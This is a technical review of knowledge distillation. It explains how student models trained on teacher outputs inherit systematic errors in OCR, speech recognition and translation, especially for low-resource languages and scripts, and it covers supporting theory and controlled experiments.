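# Errors That Student Models Inherit from Teacher Models in Low-Resource Languages and Scripts

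## How a model is trained on another model's outputs

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger, slower and more accurate. Engineers use it in image classification, machine translation, speech recognition and optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of a page into text. It appeals most when there is plenty of raw data but few correct answers to train on, as is the case for most of the world's languages. The basic procedure does not mark which of the teacher's answers are wrong, so if the teacher regularly outputs the wrong letter or puts the lines of a page in the wrong order, the student is trained on those mistakes along with the correct answers.

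Suppose a team wants a small model that reads scanned pages in Khmer. It collects page images that nobody has transcribed, runs the teacher on each one and stores the resulting text. These stored texts are pseudo-labels: they stand in for the transcriptions a person would have made. The team then shows the student each image and has it predict the pseudo-label one token at a time, a token being a character, a word or a piece of a word. After each batch of pages, the training program adjusts the student's weights (its internal numbers) to make the pseudo-label more probable. In symbols, with *x* for the image and *ŷ* for the teacher's text, training minimises

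−Σ log p(*ŷ*ₜ | *ŷ*₁ … *ŷ*ₜ₋₁, *x*)

where the sum runs over every position *t* in the text. A wrong token counts in this sum exactly as a right one does, as Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, point out. It also does damage further along, because the student practises each later token with the teacher's earlier tokens as context, mistakes included.

The training sets can be very large. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025) used about 260,000 pages labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o. *LightOnOCR* (Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin, 2026) used 43 million pages, most of them transcribed by a teacher. OpenAI trained the third large version of its Whisper speech recogniser on 4 million hours of audio transcribed by the second version, plus 1 million hours with loosely matched transcripts from other sources.

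### Three forms of distillation

The name comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who worked mainly with classifiers. A classifier gives every possible answer a probability, and the small probabilities carry information too. A picture of a BMW has very little chance of being labelled a garbage truck, but far more chance of that than of being labelled a carrot. Hinton and colleagues trained the student to match the whole set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. To make the small ones count, they divided the teacher's raw scores *z* by a "temperature" *T* before converting them:

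qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A higher temperature *T* flattens the probabilities, so less likely outputs count more in training. The inputs for this step need no human labels.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that a large network made 67 test errors on handwritten digits, while a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. Adding soft targets from the large network reduced the smaller one's errors to 74. A student trained without any images of 3s still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after a single number, its bias against answering "3", was corrected. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. So a teacher's behaviour can reach a student through examples that do not seem to contain it.

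Translation is harder to fit into this scheme because the output is a whole sentence, and an early mistake can cause more errors later in the sentence. The student could learn to match the teacher's probabilities word by word, but *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) trains it to imitate complete sentences instead. There are far too many possible sentences to sum over, so the method uses only one for each source sentence. A trained teacher translates the training sentences using beam search, which extends several promising partial translations at once and returns the best-scoring one. The student then trains on these translations as if they were ordinary data.

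That is a crude approximation. When they kept only the single best continuation at each step, the chosen sentence held on average 1.3% of the teacher's total probability for German and English, and 2.3% for Thai and English. Still, their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. The approximation discards the teacher's probabilities, so the student gets the same target word whether the teacher gave it 51% or 99%.

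Pseudo-labelling in speech recognition and OCR works in much the same way, with recordings or page images as the input. *Distil-Whisper* (Gandhi, von Platen and Rush, 2023) describes it as sequence-level distillation, in which the teacher's transcript replaces the human one and the training formula stays the same. *Distil-Whisper* also added a second term that matched Whisper's probabilities at each token, with a weight of 0.8 against 1.0 for the pseudo-labels. This term requires the teacher's probabilities, and commercial services often return little more than text.

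According to *AT-ST* (2021), "pseudo-labelling" in OCR properly means further training the model that produced the labels, and "self-training" means training a new model on the enlarged dataset, but authors use the terms interchangeably. In both cases, the training targets are machine transcriptions, which contain errors.

### Why people do it

A student model can be cheaper and faster to run than its teacher. Poznanski and colleagues estimate that converting a million pages costs $190 with their student and $6,240 with GPT-4o, even at GPT-4o's discounted batch rate. Gandhi and colleagues' distilled version of Whisper ran 5.8 times faster than the original with 51% fewer parameters, and its word error rate on unfamiliar English recordings stayed within one percentage point of the original's.

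For low-resource languages, those with little digital text, speech or labelled data, the shortage of human labels probably matters more than the shortage of text or speech. Even *WorldSpeech* (2026), a corpus built to cover many languages in depth, has more than 1,000 hours of human-labelled speech for only 24 of its 76 languages. Nigerian Pidgin has some 80 million speakers, but *Sometin Beta Pass Notin* (Ogun, 2026) had only 5.4 hours of transcribed Pidgin speech to train on. Radio shows and podcasts were plentiful, and Ogun used existing single-language recognisers to transcribe about 10,000 hours of speech in four Nigerian languages.

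The resulting student outperformed its teachers, with the average word error rate across those four languages and Nigerian English falling from 36.6% to 26.1%. Distillation alone does not account for all of the improvement, since the student also trained on human transcripts and separate language models had cleaned up the teachers' output. The paper's title is Pidgin for "something is better than nothing", which is a fair case for the practice, because with five hours of transcribed speech the alternative to an imperfect teacher may be no usable system.

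### Systematic and random errors

The distinction between systematic and random error partly explains how a student can do better than the model it copies. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of the error that, over repeated measurements, "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner", and random error as the part that varies unpredictably. Averaging many measurements shrinks the random error but not the systematic error. The Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program's *Types of Measurement Error* makes this point about dietary surveys, where people misreport what they eat in the same direction every time.

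Training on a teacher's outputs for many similar inputs can cancel out scattered errors but not consistent ones, much as averaging repeated measurements does. In an invented example, the Yorùbá letter ẹ appears 1,000 times in a set of pages. One teacher reads it correctly 400 times and writes a plain "e" the other 600. A second teacher also reads it correctly 400 times, but spreads its 600 mistakes evenly over ten other letters, 60 each. Although the teachers are equally accurate, a student that learns the most common output for that letter will write "e" if trained on the first teacher's outputs and ẹ if trained on the second's.

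Real students don't always follow this pattern, because neural networks can also memorise individual targets, including random mistakes. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a speech recogniser on pseudo-labels in the ordinary way, it reproduced nearly 100% of the teacher's wrong words exactly.

### Counting errors

Researchers usually score a transcription by its character error rate. OCR-D, a German project for reading historical prints, gives the standard formula:

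character error rate = (insertions + substitutions + deletions) / characters in the correct text

The top line is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one text into the other. The word error rate is calculated the same way, with words in place of characters. A sign with "the well" on its first line and "is dry" on its second has four words, or 15 characters counting the spaces and the line break.

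| Output | Mistake | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| the wall / is dry | One character substituted | 1/15 = 6.7% | 1/4 = 25% |
| the old well / is dry | One word invented | 4/15 = 26.7% | 1/4 = 25% |
| is dry / the well | Two lines swapped | 14/15 = 93.3% | 4/4 = 100% |

The invented word counts as four edits, one for each of its three letters and one for a space. The swap counts as 14, although every character is right, because the formula has no edit for moving text. The shortest repair deletes seven characters at one end and inserts them at the other.

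A reading-order error of this kind can outweigh all the other errors on a real page. *End-to-End Page-Level Assessment of Handwritten Text Recognition* (Vidal, Toselli and colleagues, 2023) shows a two-column manuscript passage in which the software recognised every word correctly and still scored a 70% word error rate. As Bourne, Simbeye and Nockels (2026) note in *The Character Error Vector*, using the character error rate means assuming that the software has divided up the page correctly, and often it has not.

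A model can add any amount of invented text, so the error rate can exceed 100%. OCR-D therefore prefers a version that also counts insertions in the denominator. Scripts with accents and combining marks need another precaution, because Unicode, the standard computer encoding for text, can store "ä" either as one unit or as a letter plus a mark, and a careless comparison will count the two as different.

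None of these numbers measures how bad a mistake is for the reader. Writing "wall" for "well" is a one-character error, but it changes the meaning. Because "wall" is also an English word, this is the sort of mistake to expect from a language prior, which is a model's expectation of likely text. The model relies on it when the image is unclear.

### Where a student's errors come from

An inherited error is one that the student would not have made if it had been trained on correct targets instead of the teacher's outputs. Identifying such errors requires a control student, a second model with the same size and starting point but trained on human-made targets. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained such pairs for five translation directions, varying only the targets within each pair. Kumar and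 colleagues made an equivalent comparison for English banking calls. Their speech recogniser had a word error rate of 10.27% after training on human transcripts and 17.21% after training on Whisper's, so the teacher's labels raised the error rate by about seven percentage points.

That gap is a net figure, and training on the teacher's transcripts can sometimes give the better result. With under six hours of Hindi audio, the same kind of student had a character error rate of 27.0% when trained on human transcripts and 24.3% when trained on Whisper's, even though Whisper had got about a quarter of the words wrong. The reason is unclear. A teacher's output may be easier to learn from because it is more regular than human transcription, an explanation that earlier researchers have offered for translation.

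A student's mistakes can come from its starting weights as well as from the teacher's outputs, since few people train a student from scratch. Kumar and colleagues started with a speech recogniser trained on English audiobooks. Before it had seen any teacher labels in Hindi, Hebrew, Vietnamese or Serbian, it transcribed speech in those languages as English-like approximations of the sounds, in Latin letters. Anyone who saw this in a finished student might well call it a cross-script hallucination (text in a different script from the correct one) and wrongly blame the teacher.

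A student and its teacher may also fail on the same input independently, because the input is hard. *uDistil-Whisper* (Waheed, Kadaoui and colleagues, 2024) tested a speech recogniser that got 7.6% of words wrong on a benchmark of mostly standard Arabic and 65.0% wrong on Saudi recordings with a lot of dialect. Faint scans have a similar effect on models that read scanned pages. Poznanski and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to invent text when the image was ambiguous. Difficulty does depend on training, though, and dialect speech would presumably be easier for a model trained on more of it.

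Finally, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower task) can weaken skills the model already had. When Taghadouini and colleagues taught their page-reading model to also report where pictures are, its transcription got slightly worse. A model could lose skill in a whole script the same way. Poznanski and colleagues filtered non-English documents out of their training pages, so if their student reads Khmer worse than the model it started from, lost skill is a likelier explanation than errors copied from the teacher, which supplied hardly any Khmer.

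A good control student has the same starting weights, inputs and fine-tuning as the student being tested, so any difference between the two comes mostly from the teacher's outputs. However, this comparison can miss tendencies that the student inherits through weights copied from the teacher. Gandhi and colleagues built their student from Whisper, copying all of the part that processes sound and the first and last layers of the part that writes text. Such a student can have one of the teacher's tendencies before it is trained on any pseudo-label, and a control student built from the same layers would have it too.

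## Theory: which teacher errors a student copies

A student trained on a teacher's outputs minimizes its training loss by reproducing the teacher exactly, mistakes included. Whether the student makes a particular mistake depends on how often the teacher makes it and whether anything in the input predicts it.

### Why the loss is lowest at the teacher

Take one position in a text. The teacher gives each character *c* a probability p(c), and the student gives it q(c). If the training targets are samples from the teacher, the average loss at that position is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

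−Σ p(c) log q(c) = −Σ p(c) log p(c) + Σ p(c) log (p(c)/q(c))

The first part on the right depends only on the teacher, so training cannot change it. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is never negative, because log *x* ≤ *x* − 1 and so Σ p(c) log (q(c)/p(c)) ≤ Σ q(c) − Σ p(c) = 0. It equals zero only when the student gives every character the same probability as the teacher does, and neither part of the formula depends on which character is correct.

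Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 70% to the right letter and 30% to a wrong one. A student with the same probabilities has an average loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms. A student that assigns 99% to the right letter and 1% to the wrong one is closer to the correct answer, but its loss is 1.39, so training would move its probabilities back towards the teacher's.

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, give two conditions under which the same holds for whole texts. The loss at each token must be zero only when the student's and teacher's probabilities are equal, and the training contexts must include every text the teacher could produce.

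A real training set is finite, so it gives the student only an estimate of the teacher's probabilities, and more teacher-labelled pages improve that estimate. The added pages usually make a poor student more accurate for a while, since a decent teacher is closer to the truth than an untrained student. But they do this by bringing the student's predictions closer to the teacher's, so adding more of them will not correct the teacher's errors.

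Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, showed this with handwritten digits. They trained a small teacher network on only 200 images, which left it 84% to 86% accurate. They then trained a student network of the same design on the teacher's outputs for 60,000 digit images and up to 697,932 more from a related collection. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of the test set and was no more accurate. The teacher was wrong on about 15% of it, so the student must have copied nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

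On CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, the student's agreement with its teacher never came near 99%. The student started out more accurate than the teacher, but as Stanton and colleagues added teacher-labelled images, it agreed with the teacher more often and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's. When the teacher was a group of three networks that was more accurate than the student, the same extra data raised the student's accuracy slightly.

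Two students can also be equally close to a teacher but differ in how close they are to the truth. This is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because nobody knows the true probabilities, so Tiapkin and colleagues set up an experiment where they were known. They treated the probabilities of a 3-billion-parameter language model as the truth, trained a smaller teacher on that model's outputs, and trained a still smaller student on the teacher's. The student made 50 passes over a fixed set of news summaries written by the teacher. On prompts it had not trained on, the student kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the truth first fell and then rose.

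The researchers call this teacher hacking. It did not occur when they generated fresh outputs for every batch, and one to three passes over the fixed set did no harm. Using fewer prompts with more outputs per prompt made it worse. A low-resource project that makes many passes over a small set of pages seems more exposed to it than a large project.

*Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes a cruder case, in which the student trains on text it has generated and the teacher supplies the target probabilities for each token. If the student starts repeating a phrase, the teacher also assigns a high probability to the phrase continuing, so the two models' predictions appear to match. In one test, sixteen repetitions cut the measured KL divergence by a factor of 63, though the text was no better.

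### A worked example with one letter

The letter ə is common in Azerbaijani, and a teacher that has seen little Azerbaijani might sometimes read it as "e". In this invented example, the teacher samples its output, so it can transcribe the same letter in different ways. The student trains on a very large number of these transcriptions and learns the teacher's probabilities exactly.

| Teacher's error rate on ə | Student's probabilities | Correct if the student picks the likeliest character | Correct if the student samples |
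|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | ə 70%, e 30% | 100% | 70% |
| 60% | ə 40%, e 60% | 0% | 40% |

Systems that transcribe text usually output the most likely character or something close to it. If the teacher misreads ə as "e" 30% of the time, the student outputs ə every time and makes no errors on that letter. If the teacher misreads it 60% of the time, the student outputs "e" every time and does worse than the teacher, which still gets 40% right. In both rows the student has learned the teacher's probabilities. Choosing the most likely character then removes an error that the teacher makes less than half the time, but turns one that the teacher makes more than half the time into an error the student always makes.

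*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. If every input has exactly one correct label, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the true labels exactly when the correct label is the most frequent noisy label for every input. The paper also defines a measure of how much signal the noisy labels carry. For each label other than the best true one, it divides the most frequent noisy label's lead over that label by the best true label's lead over it, then takes the smallest result. For ə at a 30% error rate, this gives (0.7 − 0.3)/(1 − 0) = 0.4. At 60%, it gives 0.

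Where the signal is zero, their lower bound implies that no learning method can guarantee better results than guessing if it has only the noisy labels, however many there are. It needs another source of information, such as a few pages transcribed by a person.

With more than two candidate letters, a student can still learn the correct one from a teacher that is wrong more than half the time, if the teacher's mistakes are scattered, as in the earlier Yorùbá example. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Who Said What* by replacing correct training labels for handwritten digits at random with one of the other nine digits. A small network had a test error of 1.01% when trained on correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. Even at 80%, the correct digit was the most frequent label, at 20% against about 9% for each of the others.

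Human labelling mistakes may be closer to this scattered kind. Zhu and colleagues studied a set of photographs in which 40% of the human labels were wrong, and tentatively estimated that a wrong label was the most likely label for at most 4% of the images.

A letter must also occur often enough for its correct labels to reliably outnumber the wrong ones. Suppose a teacher misreads a letter 45% of the time, always in the same way. If the letter occurs 1,001 times in the training pages, the chance that most of its labels are wrong is less than one in a thousand. If it occurs 11 times, the chance is 37%. So in a small corpus, a student can learn the wrong reading of a rare letter from a teacher that usually reads it correctly.

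### When the errors follow a pattern

The ə example assumes that the teacher errs independently at each letter, with a fixed probability, and that the student cannot tell one occurrence from another. Real errors rarely fit these assumptions. Suppose 30% of the scans are faint, and the teacher reads ə correctly on every clean scan but writes "e" on every faint one. Its overall error rate is still 30%. But faintness is visible in the image, so the student learns to write ə on clean scans and "e" on faint ones, copying every error.

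The surrounding word can cause a teacher to misread a letter, just as faint ink can. The Azerbaijani for "come" is *gəl*, and the Turkish is *gel*. A teacher with a strong language prior for Turkish might get ə right in most words but wrong in this one. The student's input includes the neighbouring letters, so it can learn to read ə as "e" between "g" and "l". Zhu and colleagues' condition applies to each kind of input separately, so even if the teacher's average error rate is low, the student can still copy its errors on a word or typeface where it usually outputs the wrong letter.

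The example also assumes that the teacher samples its output. Many pipelines instead have it choose the most likely character, or use beam search, which has a similar effect. If every image of the letter were identical, the threshold would then apply earlier, when the teacher labels the data. A teacher that gives ə a probability of 70% would write ə every time, and one that gives it 40% would write "e" every time. The student's targets for that letter would be all correct or all wrong, and its accuracy would match the teacher's.

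The all-wrong case is also harder to notice, because a teacher that always picks its most likely character gives the same wrong answer on every run. If the teacher sampled instead, with a 60% error rate, it would still write ə in 40% of its transcriptions, and comparing repeated runs would reveal its uncertainty.

On real pages no two images of a letter are exactly the same, so even this teacher may write ə for some and "e" for others. But its errors are now a fixed function of the image. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue that theories of random label noise do not describe this situation well, because the teacher gets certain inputs wrong and no random process is corrupting the labels.

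Their alternative relies on neighbours, meaning inputs similar enough that the student tends to give them the same answer. If a misread ə has many correctly read neighbours, the student cannot reproduce the misreading without departing from the teacher's labels on some of those neighbours, which raises its training loss, so it may learn the correct reading instead. If the misread letters mostly resemble one another, the student can copy the errors without this increase in loss. The proof assumes that the teacher is wrong on less than half of each class, so it does not cover the 60% case.

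Lang and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews. Their teacher labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and otherwise gave no label. Of the reviews it labelled, it got 11% of the negative ones and 33% of the positive ones wrong. The students were simple classifiers built on a pretrained text model. Their worst error rates over five training runs were 4% on negative reviews and 35% on positive ones, so they corrected the teacher only on the negative reviews. The measured links between wrongly and correctly labelled neighbours were also stronger for the negative reviews.

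The student's design also affects which errors it copies. A student that only counted words could have learned the teacher's rule and reproduced all of the teacher's labels.

### Using the teacher to estimate the student's errors

In all of these cases the student is trained to match the teacher. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, compare this with a different use of the same teacher. In their setup, the source examples have labels, which may be noisy but are right on average. The target examples have no labels and may be of a different kind, but the student has to do well on them. The teacher is a type of model that the researchers can refit to the source data whenever they like. It has a built-in bias, for instance because it is too small to represent the true pattern.

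The ordinary method, which they call soft matching, fits the teacher to the source labels, runs it on the target inputs and trains the student on the results. This is pseudo-labelling, with probabilities as the targets when the task is classification. Their alternative, residual-as-teacher, goes in rounds:

1. Run the current student on the source inputs and subtract the labels from its answers. The differences are its residuals.
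2. Fit the teacher to predict those residuals from the inputs.
3. Use the fitted teacher to estimate the student's residuals on the target inputs.
4. Subtract a fraction of these estimates from the student's target answers, retrain the student on the corrected answers, and start again.

When the task is to predict a number with squared error, soft matching and residual-as-teacher differ in the values used to fit the teacher. Let T be the operation of fitting the teacher to a set of source values and evaluating it on the target inputs, *y* the source labels, and *f* the student's predictions on the source inputs. Soft matching trains the student on T(y). Residual-as-teacher, if there is no penalty on the student's complexity, stops changing the student when T(f − y) = 0, meaning that the teacher predicts zero error for the student on the target inputs.

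Suppose a teacher always returns 80% of the value it should, and the true value is 10. A student trained by soft matching learns 8, and more data only brings its estimate closer to 8. Under residual-as-teacher, a student that starts at 0 has a residual of −10. The teacher estimates this as −8, so the student moves to 8. The next residual is −2, which the teacher estimates as −1.6, so the student moves to 9.6, then to 9.92, and keeps approaching 10. The teacher is as biased as before, but the error it estimates shrinks at each step. The method can make up for a teacher that understates a pattern, but not for one that misses it completely, because a teacher that returned 0% of the value would leave the student at 0.

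Yamamoto and Wainwright prove the gap for kernel ridge regression, which predicts a value for a new input from its similarity to earlier ones and includes a penalty that keeps the fitted function smooth. The teacher has a fixed penalty, which shrinks its predictions much as in the illustration. The student's penalty is adjustable. For soft matching, the worst-case average squared error satisfies

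error ≥ c₁R²

where *R* is a limit on the size of the true function and c₁ is a constant. Neither more source examples nor any choice of the student's penalty gets the error below this floor. For residual-as-teacher, with a suitable penalty,

error ≤ c₀R² (σ²/(nR²))^(2β/(2α+1))

where *n* is the number of labelled source examples and σ² is the amount of noise in their labels. This bound goes to zero as *n* grows. The authors also prove that no method using the same data can achieve a faster rate in the worst case.

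The exponents α and β describe how quickly successive patterns in the source and target data, respectively, fall off in importance. When they are equal, there is no shift between the two kinds of data. The theorem includes that case, so a biased teacher is enough to produce the floor on soft matching's error, even without a shift. The shift changes how fast residual-as-teacher improves. With β = 1, a thousand times as many labelled target examples would reduce the bound by a factor of 100. The same increase in labelled source examples also gives a factor of 100 when there is no shift, but about 16 when α = 2 and about 250 when α = 0.75, so the shift can hurt or help.

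In simulations, Yamamoto and Wainwright saw the same gap with other kernels and with small neural networks. They also tested both methods on ImageNette, a set of 13,394 photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. The clean photographs were the source, and copies pixelated or distorted at five levels of severity were the target. The student was a linear classifier and the teachers were small neural networks, all working from 40 features that a standard image network had extracted. One teacher passed the features through a layer of 4 units, which made it strongly biased, and another had 16 units in that layer.

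Soft matching, which copies the teacher, had slightly lower cross-entropy on the target images when corruption was low and the images were close to those the teacher had learned from. As the corruption grew, residual-as-teacher overtook it. This happened with both teachers on pixelated images. With the other distortion, a kind of elastic blur, the advantage of residual-as-teacher was much larger for the teacher with 4 units.

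The proof is about kernel regression, so it applies to language models only by analogy. The source would be pages in well-resourced languages, the target would be pages in Khmer, and the bias would come from a teacher trained mostly on the source languages. The analogy fits the problem fairly well, since it suggests why adding more pseudo-labelled Khmer would not remove a consistent misreading. It fits the remedy less well, because in the proof the source and target data vary in the same ways but in different proportions. English pages contain no Khmer letters, so the student's errors on English are a poor guide to its errors on Khmer. For the remedy to work, the source would probably have to include some correctly transcribed Khmer.

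Residual-as-teacher also requires refitting the teacher in every round, which a team that buys transcriptions from a commercial service cannot normally do. Other corrections modify the training loss, including one that Dao, Kamath and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* for teachers that underfit their data. Researchers have since tried to correct teacher bias in language models.

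### Why students still differ from their teachers

If the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher, a student with the same architecture should learn to match it exactly. Stanton and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100 such a student did not match its teacher, even on the training images. Larger students did not match their teachers much better, so size was not the main reason. They concluded that training did not reach the lowest loss.

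*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) compared the student's and teacher's probabilities on individual examples, in more than 20 combinations of models and datasets. In most combinations, the student exaggerated the teacher's level of confidence. In the image tasks, the student was often even less sure than the teacher on examples where the teacher was unsure. In most of the text tasks, the student was more confident than the teacher on examples where the teacher was already confident.

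Their explanation starts from gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps. It learns the strongest patterns in the data first. In a simple linear model that has trained for a time *t*, the share it has learned of a pattern with strength λ is

1 − e^(−λt)

A student that stops training early learns only a fraction of each pattern in its teacher's outputs. If the teacher also stopped early, the fraction of the original pattern that the student learns is the product of the two fractions. For example, if the teacher has learned 99% of a strong pattern and 50% of a weak one, a student that trains for as long will learn 98% of the strong pattern and 25% of the weak one. Nagarajan and colleagues proved this bias towards strong patterns for linear regression and observed it in small neural networks.

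Exaggerating the teacher's confidence levels can make the student better than its teacher. In one experiment, some of the CIFAR-100 training images had wrong labels. The teacher had low confidence in those labels because isolated mistakes are weak patterns. The student had even lower confidence in them, and its accuracy was 3% higher than that of its teacher, which had the same architecture. Translation students can show a similar amplified denoising. *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (2023) found that students trained on noisy pseudo-labels, such as a large language model's, tend to settle on the cleaner ones. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025), a theoretical study of linear models, found that the best labels for a student were consistently more extreme than the original model's probabilities, which also suggests that some exaggeration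 is useful.

None of this helps much against a systematic error. If a teacher writes "e" for most occurrences of ə, the substitution is a strong pattern in the training data, and a student that favours strong patterns will probably keep it. A rare letter that the teacher has only partly learned is a weak pattern, so the student may drop it even where the teacher used it correctly.

Nagarajan and colleagues found that distillation can hurt a student when the teacher has not learned its training data well. They trained one CIFAR-100 teacher until it got every training image right and another until it had fitted only half of them. Distillation from the first teacher improved students of identical design, while distillation from the second made them worse. The researchers suggest that the second teacher had only partly learned some important patterns and that distillation weakened them further.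 Switching from the teacher's outputs to the original labels partway through training helped the second teacher's student but hurt the first's. A teacher that has barely seen a script is probably more like the second one, but a low-resource script may have few correct labels to switch to.

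## Controlled experiments: students with and without a teacher

In theory, a student copies the errors its teacher makes consistently and loses many of the scattered ones. Comparing the student with a control student trained on human-made targets is a fairer test of this than comparing it with its teacher, because student and teacher usually differ in size as well as in training.

### Memorized text and hallucinations in translation

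Dankers and Raunak made this comparison for translation between English and German and between English and Polish, in both directions, and from French to German. Their training data came from a 2020 machine translation conference and had 48 million sentence pairs for English and German, 12 million for English and Polish, and 14 million for French and German. For each direction, they trained a large model, the teacher, on the human translations for 300,000 weight updates. The teacher then translated every source sentence in the training data. A smaller model, the student, trained on the teacher's translations for 100,000 updates, and a control model the same size as the student trained for the same number of updates on the human translations.

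The students did well on BLEU, the usual measure of how far a translation's wording overlaps with a human translation, on a scale of 0 to 100. From English to German, the teacher scored 33.1. Of the two small models, the student scored 32.5 and the control 30.2. The student also scored below its teacher and above the control in the other four directions.

The researchers then counted three rare kinds of failure. In extractive memorization, a model produces the exact human translation of a training sentence after reading at most 75% of that sentence. Given a Polish phrase about the team of Trinidad and Tobago with the mention of football removed, a teacher and its student both wrote "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". They counted a translation as a natural hallucination if the model gave it at least five times for different source sentences and a scoring program did not rate it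 a good match. In an oscillatory hallucination, the model repeats a pair of words ten or more times although the source does not. One student translated a sentence about stewards publishing revelations as a German sentence about saints that kept repeating "in der Regel" ("as a rule").

Each cell below gives the percentage rates for the teacher, the student and the control, in that order. The rates for extractive memorization are shares of the training translations that the model reproduced exactly. The other rates are shares of the training sentences.

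| Direction | Extractive memorization | Natural hallucination | Oscillatory hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.875 / 0.627 / 0.356 | 0.699 / 0.648 / 0.559 | 0.012 / 0.021 / 0.014 |
| German to English | 0.590 / 0.446 / 0.320 | 0.614 / 0.583 / 0.487 | 0.020 / 0.032 / 0.023 |
| Polish to English | 3.744 / 1.433 / 0.836 | 1.203 / 1.192 / 1.107 | 0.021 / 0.044 / 0.048 |
| English to Polish | 4.736 / 3.347 / 2.394 | 1.737 / 1.737 / 1.610 | 0.016 / 0.037 / 0.033 |
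| French to German | 0.546 / 0.407 / 0.257 | 0.799 / 0.784 / 0.666 | 0.018 / 0.073 / 0.045 |

On average, extractive memorization was 57% more common in the students than in the controls, and natural hallucination was 13.8% more common. Both rates were higher in every translation direction. Oscillatory hallucination was 31% more common on average, but the increase ranged from none for Polish to English to 62% for French to German. These failures are rare. From English to German, the student looped on about 21 sentences in 100,000 and the control on 14. However, a made-up sentence can do more harm than an ordinary mistranslation.

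For extractive memorization and natural hallucination, the teacher generally has the highest rate, the control the lowest, and the student something in between, as one would expect if the student picks up part of the teacher's behaviour. However, the student memorized more of the human translations than the control did, even though the control trained on all of them and the student saw only the 18.4% that its teacher reproduced word for word. Dankers and Raunak call this surprising and do not settle the cause. Perhaps the teacher's memorized sentences reach the student unchanged while the rest arrive in simpler, more regular wording, which leaves a small model more capacity for memorizing.

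The students also memorized text from their teachers, which made up 59% of the extractive memorization found in them. One training line read "Electrical industry in Dominican Republic AmarillasLatinas.net", and the teacher had kept the website's name in its German translation. When the researchers cut the line off after "Dominican", the student still added the website and the teacher did not. So a student can turn a harmless teacher output into a hallucination that the teacher does not produce.

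The teacher has the lowest loop rate in every direction, so the student cannot simply be copying the teacher's loops. Part of the problem was that the teacher translated by picking the most probable word at each step. When Dankers and Raunak had the teacher use beam search with several candidates instead, the student's loop rate fell below the control's. Its rate of natural hallucinations fell only slightly and stayed well above the control's. Of the three increases, the one in natural hallucinations therefore looks the hardest to remove by changing the search. A bigger student trained for English to German translated better than its teacher and memorized less, but hallucinated more.

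The control in this experiment trained on imperfect targets, because large translation datasets contain many mismatched pairs, such as a French line about a cheese dairy beside a German one about expensive cheese made from donkey's milk. Dankers and Raunak sorted the training pairs with a program that estimates translation quality on a scale of 0 to 1. On pairs that scored below 0.6, the student translated better than both the control and the teacher, an example of the amplified denoising that theory predicts. For the cheese dairy line, the student's translation scored 0.62, while the teacher's and the control's both scored 0.47. The student also rarely reproduced the teacher's low-confidence translations.

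This benefit depends on how bad the human data is. A low-resource project with a small set of carefully checked transcriptions would have less noise for a teacher to remove, so the hallucinations it adds might matter more by comparison.

Dankers and Raunak also tried improving the teacher before training a student on its output, a method they call Adaptive-SeqKD. They fine-tuned the teacher for 200 steps on 500,000 training pairs on which it was confident and its translation nearly matched the human one. Compared with the ordinary student, the new student had 59% fewer loops and 24% less extractive memorization, with almost the same BLEU score. Loops fell in all five directions and memorization fell in four. Fine-tuning the teacher on 500,000 random pairs instead cut memorization by 12% but did not reduce loops.

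The method needs access to the teacher's weights and a lot of text that the teacher translates well. Both were available here. English, German, French and Polish are all well-resourced languages, and even the smallest dataset had 12 million sentence pairs.

### Better averages, worse results for some groups

Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on particular categories falls. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, found this in image classification. Every picture had a correct label, so it was easy to train a control student on those labels alone. The distilled student trained on a mixture of the correct label and the teacher's probabilities. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, distillation between two networks of the same design raised average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but lowered accuracy on the ten hardest classes by 2.6 points.

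On the smaller CIFAR-100 collection, distillation improved accuracy even on the hardest class, by 3.3 points. Lukasik and colleagues then removed images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. Distillation still raised average accuracy, from 43.2% to 45.4%, but it lowered accuracy on the ten hardest classes from 2.3% to 0.9%. The loss is only 1.4 points because the control hardly recognised those classes, but it is more than half of the control's accuracy on them.

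To find the cause, they sorted the 100 classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five of the groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one, and the student was usually less accurate than the teacher. This fits the theory, in which a student learns the wrong answer wherever the teacher's most likely label is wrong.

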